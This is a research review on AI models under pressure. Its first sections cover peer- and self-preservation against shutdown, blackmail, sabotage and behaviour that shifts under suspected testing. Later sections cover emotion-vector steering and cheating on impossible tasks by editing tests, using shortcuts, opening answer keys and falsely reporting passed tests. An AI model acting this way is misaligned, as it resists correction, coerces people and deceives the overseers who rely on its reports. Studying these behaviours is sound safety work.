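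How often models prevented a shutdown depended heavily on the model and the scenario. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials of one scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the job openly and called the shutdown unethical. Knowing of another agent also made some models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own shutdown 31 per cent of the time when it knew of another agent and 1 per cent of the time otherwise.

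Instrumental self-preservation does not easily explain this, because protecting the other agent meant doing the assigned task badly. The models protected cooperative agents more, as they might if those agents would be useful in future work, but they also protected some uncooperative ones. Kahn contrasts these results with earlier work at Google DeepMind, in which models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once the instructions no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the study of protection between models, said her team's instructions had not stressed this either.

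Song's team did not know why the models protected other agents. It suggested role-playing, patterns in the training data, a real motive to preserve others, or safety training that had given the models too broad an idea of harm. A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the person about as much, which makes loyalty to other AIs a less likely explanation. Either reluctance to hurt a colleague or imitation of how people treat colleagues would explain both results.

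The replication mostly found the same pattern as the original, with more protection for more trusted colleagues, but the rates were less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team also got different results when it ran that model again, possibly because Google had changed it. The 99.7 per cent figure may therefore no longer hold.

### Suspicion of a test

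A model that thinks its situation is a test may not behave as it would in a real one. In the original blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. This could mean that the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, in which case tests would understate the danger. But the researchers did not control what the model believed in each run, and the reasoning that led it to doubt the story might also have led it to reject blackmail for other reasons.

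Suspicion can also increase resistance. In DeepMind's first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the shutdown notice as possibly part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply immediately. It sometimes treated finishing the maths despite the notice as the real challenge. When it was instructed in advance to allow shutdown, this suspicion appeared in 89 per cent of failures. There were far fewer failures, however, so those involving suspicion fell from about 31 to 14 per cent of all runs. Clearer instructions may have worked partly by making the exercise look less like a puzzle.

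A better way to measure the effect is to tell models that they are in a test. When Zhang and colleagues did this, self-preservation fell only from 68 to 60 per cent. They could read the reasoning of three models. For two of these, the reasoning described almost every conversation as a test, but both models still showed self-preservation. However, blackmail is more blatant than stalling, so a model under observation might avoid blackmail but still stall.

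Newer models differ in how often they write that they might be in a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent could sabotage research it objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5. Models from other developers did so in at most 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the research in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show any effect. A model may suspect a test without writing it down.

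More realistic tests avoid some of these problems. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each of their recordings was to come from a test. With the shutdown request included, the two sets of standard problems averaged 0.95 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The programmers' sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 average for recordings of genuine use. The agents' low rate of non-compliance in those sessions, 1.4 per cent, is therefore less likely to be the result of agents behaving well because they suspected a test. But the sessions only showed how agents responded after a shutdown request arrived, so an agent that had talked its operator out of sending one would have counted as fully compliant.

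## Emotion-like states inside language models

Arkin expected robots to lack fear and anger because designers could leave those emotions out. That is reasonable for software whose rules people write, but developers don't write a language model's rules one by one. They first train the model to predict the next words in a huge amount of text, most of it by people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that tracks emotions will predict such text better.

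Developers then train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may rely on what it has learned about people for the rest. If cornered people in its training text often lie or make threats, a cornered assistant might do the same, whether or not the model feels anything.

Habits learned from people would also influence such a model's choices, so it would not be an emotionless agent. Researchers can test for this influence by changing a model's internal activity while keeping the task the same.

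### How Anthropic's researchers found emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.

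They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity, a long list of numbers that it computes for every token (a word or part of a word). They averaged the activity in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have become clear. Then they calculated a vector for each emotion:

vector for "desperate" = average activity in "desperate" stories − average activity across all the emotions

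The result is a vector, a direction in the model's activity. To filter out patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers also recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the main ways it varied, and removed them from every vector.

The vectors were most active on passages that expressed the matching emotion. But Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows that vocabulary alone can reveal a lot about emotion. Barenholtz used much simpler word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near one another, and averaged them over each story. This was enough to pick the right emotion out of 12 for 41 to 51 per cent of stories that never named it, compared with about 8 per cent by guessing.

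Another of Anthropic's checks is harder to explain by vocabulary. The researchers changed only the dose in messages from a user who had taken Tylenol. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a similar test, a "terrified" vector was more active at the dangerous dose even though the user claimed to feel great, so the model was not just copying the user's mood.

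### Steering a model towards blackmail

Steering means adding or subtracting a vector in a model's activity while it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario with the unfaithful executive. Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. The released version rarely does so.

| Change to the model's activity | Effect on blackmail |
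|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More common |
| More "calm" | Less common |
| Somewhat more "anger" | More common |
| Much more "anger" | The model told the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | More common |

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering a model towards desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the same figures, but describes the steering as both towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and adds that steering the opposite way reduced blackmail to zero.

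When steered strongly towards "anger", the model gave up its leverage by revealing the secret, as a furious person might. "Nervous" is closer to fear, and the model blackmailed more often when it was reduced, so nervousness seems to have acted as a restraint, as fear sometimes does in people. Jhaveri and colleagues describe another steering study in which a vector for pain led models to choose harmful actions in 25 to 75 per cent of trials, up from between 0 and 4 per cent. A fear vector of the same size had no such effect. In these experiments, desperation and pain look more dangerous than fear.

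### Cheating on impossible tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution was too slow, the model noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property. It wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

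According to Jhaveri and colleagues, steering a model towards "desperate" raised its rate of cheating from 5 to 70 per cent, though its reasoning in some of those runs was composed and methodical. Steering towards "calm" lowered the rate. Reducing "calm" raised it by as much as adding "desperate" did, and also led to outbursts in capital letters and questions such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?"

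Anyone who read only that reasoning might have concluded the model was calmly weighing its options. This is another reason not to take models' explanations at face value in experiments such as *PropensityBench*.

### Emotion or evidence of a desperate situation

Stories about desperate people usually describe desperate situations too. Barenholtz mentions one of Anthropic's examples, about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest. A vector made from such stories might represent the characters' feelings or the fact that they have almost no options left.

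An emotionless agent would respond to the second kind of information. In the earlier example with points, the agent used the forbidden tool once it thought the permitted one had less than a 40 per cent chance of working. If steering lowered its estimate from 60 to 30 per cent, it would break the rule without any emotion. *The Value Axis* (2026) offers some evidence that models keep such estimates. It describes a direction in a small model, Qwen3-8B, that tracks how likely the current approach is to succeed, and reports that steering along it changes the model's confidence.

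Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) that emotion vectors represent situations rather than emotions. Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely and vectors for unpleasant ones made them less likely. A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoia". Peiris thinks both made the model treat the situation as one that called for care.

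Peiris's other evidence is less convincing. As the model worked on an impossible proof, its "desperate" activity fell when it settled on a trivial approach, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong answer. She finds this odd if the activity reflects emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel relieved when they wrongly think they have finished.

Peiris proposes comparing the emotion vectors with a separate tool that detects features such as "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic had used only that tool to study episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were active, something other than emotion probably caused the concealment. In the cheating runs, Anthropic could check whether features linked to cheating appeared before desperation rose. If they did, desperation probably wasn't the cause.

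In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two explanations by experiment. They had models write 1,774 stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly, and instructed them not to use emotional words. They used the difference in activity between the two kinds of story to find a direction for a task going badly. They then split this direction into a "mood" part, which overlapped with vectors for 53 emotions, and a "task" part, which did not.

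The table shows how often Qwen3.6-27B cheated on one impossible programming task when they subtracted equal amounts of different directions.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Task going badly | 39% |
| Mood part only | 33% |
| Task part only | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

A random direction made no difference, but subtracting the nostalgia vector reduced cheating by 14 points, so part of the effect may come from disturbing any emotion vector. The mood part still had a much larger effect than the task part.

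The way the model cheated also suggests something like emotion. Under moderate steering in either direction, it always identified the tests as impossible to satisfy. Steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes before it gave up and edited the tests. If the vector only supplied evidence that the task was hopeless, it should have had little effect, because the model had already identified the tests as impossible.

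Peiris's objection still applies to the mood part, because the emotion vectors behind it may also contain information about situations. A better experiment would use stories about calm people in hopeless situations and desperate people whose situations were fine. Researchers could then make separate vectors for emotion and situation, steer with each, and ask the model how likely it was to succeed without cheating. If the emotion vector increased cheating without changing that estimate, a false belief about the odds could not explain the result.

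Steering might also work by making particular words more likely. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Lihao Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that reducing arousal, or emotional intensity, raised one model's refusal rate on one set of requests from 20 to 86 per cent. They suggest that steering changed the odds of words such as "sorry" and "can't", which usually begin a refusal. This explanation is plausible for short refusals but less plausible for cheating that takes many steps.

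### What happens without steering

Steering shows the effect of a large change in activity, but changes that arise without it are smaller. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its activity in the "task going badly" direction rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the overall size of its activity. The steering dose was 25 per cent, about ten times that rise. In 73 per cent of the runs without cheating, this activity also reached the level at which other runs turned to cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore treat the state as a pressure that makes cheating more likely, with no fixed threshold.

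Two other models behaved somewhat differently. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction was as active in honest failures as in runs that ended in cheating. Subtracting it reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4 per cent, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering affected cheating on an impossible programming task but not on a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work. The business task's instructions did not make clear whether copying was allowed, so the model may not have thought it was breaking a rule.

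Jhaveri and colleagues tried to produce the same behaviour in Gemma 3 27B without steering. They rejected its answers seven times in a row, then gave it a chance to misbehave. It misbehaved 65 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from the model opening a forbidden answer key.

The model's internal frustration and desperation helped predict which conversations would end in misbehaviour, while the frustration in its writing did not. But seven rejections are also good evidence that honest attempts aren't working, so a calculating agent might open the answer key too. When Jhaveri and colleagues steered the model slightly towards desperation, misbehaviour fell by 4 points, about as much as when they steered it in a random direction. They consider this weak evidence against emotion as a cause because the steering was so slight.

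Some models also express far more distress than others. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), more than 70 per cent of eight-turn conversations with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model showed strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1 per cent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Models that write calmly may still be at risk, since Claude sometimes cheated while its reasoning remained calm.

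### Gemini's "panic"

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes behavior that looks more like human panic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing *Pokémon Blue*, a video game in which players catch creatures and use them to fight. When its creatures were weak, the model kept repeating that it had to heal them or escape. While this lasted, its reasoning seemed to get worse, and it sometimes stopped using a tool for finding routes. This happened often enough for people watching online to notice.

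A calm player would also want to heal weak creatures or leave a dangerous cave, but would have no reason to forget a tool that could help it escape. The lapse resembles the narrowed attention that Easterbrook described in people. However, the report only describes what was observed and doesn't count how often the model forgot the tool when it was not in trouble.

The repetition itself may have caused the lapse. A language model rereads its recent text before it writes more, so a page of urgent thoughts about healing could crowd out everything else. The same report describes how false statements about the game could keep the model chasing impossible goals for a long time once they got into its notes. If repetition is the cause, deleting the urgent passages should restore the model's play even if its creatures are still weak.

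### Moderate emotion may help

Emotion-like states don't always make models perform worse. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Moran Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along three scales: how pleasant an emotion is, how intense it is, and how in control someone with that emotion feels. Fear is unpleasant, intense and low in control.

An agent built on the model completed the most tasks when researchers made its state slightly unpleasant, made it slightly more intense, or slightly strengthened its sense of control. These changes improved its success rate over a neutral state by 16, 17 and 28 per cent respectively. A slightly unpleasant state also cut the risk of harmful or false answers in a safety test by 53 per cent. So two of the three ingredients of fear, unpleasantness and intensity, helped the agent in small amounts, while the third, a weaker sense of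 control, made its plans worse.

Performance fell at the extremes of steering, which the researchers compare to people doing best at moderate arousal. Extreme steering might disrupt a model whatever the direction represents, but steering randomly chosen features caused much less variation. The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best settings after seeing the results. Most of these experiments tested only one small model, and none of the tasks involved a threat.

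### How far the comparison with emotion goes

None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, so when Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. A model can still use earlier text, so a run of failures could influence it without a continuous mood.

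Amit Goldenberg and James Gross, who study emotion in people, think the term "functional emotions" is too strong. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts but does not reorganise its processing in this way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the best evidence as concerning emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

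Their argument relies on the fixed structure of the model's computation, not on measurements of its attention or speed. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen towards a task going badly, it gave up on honest attempts sooner, which is at least a little like a hurried decision. But Qwen has no body to protect and no hands to tremble, so fear's clearest effects on police officers have no counterpart in the model.

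Sofroniew and colleagues also studied only one model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined how emotion vectors are arranged in a version of Gemma 2 without assistant training, using stories written by Claude. It did not test steering, so it can't show that those vectors affect Gemma's behaviour. The steering experiments on Qwen, GPT-OSS and Gemma are better evidence that the effect extends beyond Claude, although it clearly varies between models.

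### Imitation as a cause of failure

A language model could break a rule because it has learned from human writing that people who keep failing tend to cut corners, and it continues that pattern. It could do this without a bodily fear response and even when the payoffs favour obeying the rule, so its reason would differ from that of a frightened person or someone acting purely on calculation.

Imitation need not involve emotion vectors. Peiris suggests that the models in Payne's wargames may have escalated because, in the text they learned from, crises with few options left usually end in escalation. In that case, emotion vectors might show nothing unusual, and steering the models towards "calm" might not keep them from escalating.

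The Patriot software that misclassified the British Tornado could not have failed in this way, because it had not learned from stories about desperate gunners and no description of a battle going badly could have made it more likely to fire. Arkin's expectation that machines will lack emotions is much more likely to hold for software of that kind than for a language model in the same job.

Remedies are less straightforward for language models. Anthropic suggests training models on more examples of people who stay composed under pressure, and warns that training a model to hide emotional language may only teach it to conceal what is happening inside it. After Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma on its own worked solutions, it misbehaved less when continuing the same conversations. But only two of their training methods clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection, and both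 made the model worse at correcting errors.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they doubled the dose that had cut Qwen's cheating to 39 per cent. The cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that its code had passed tests it had just failed.
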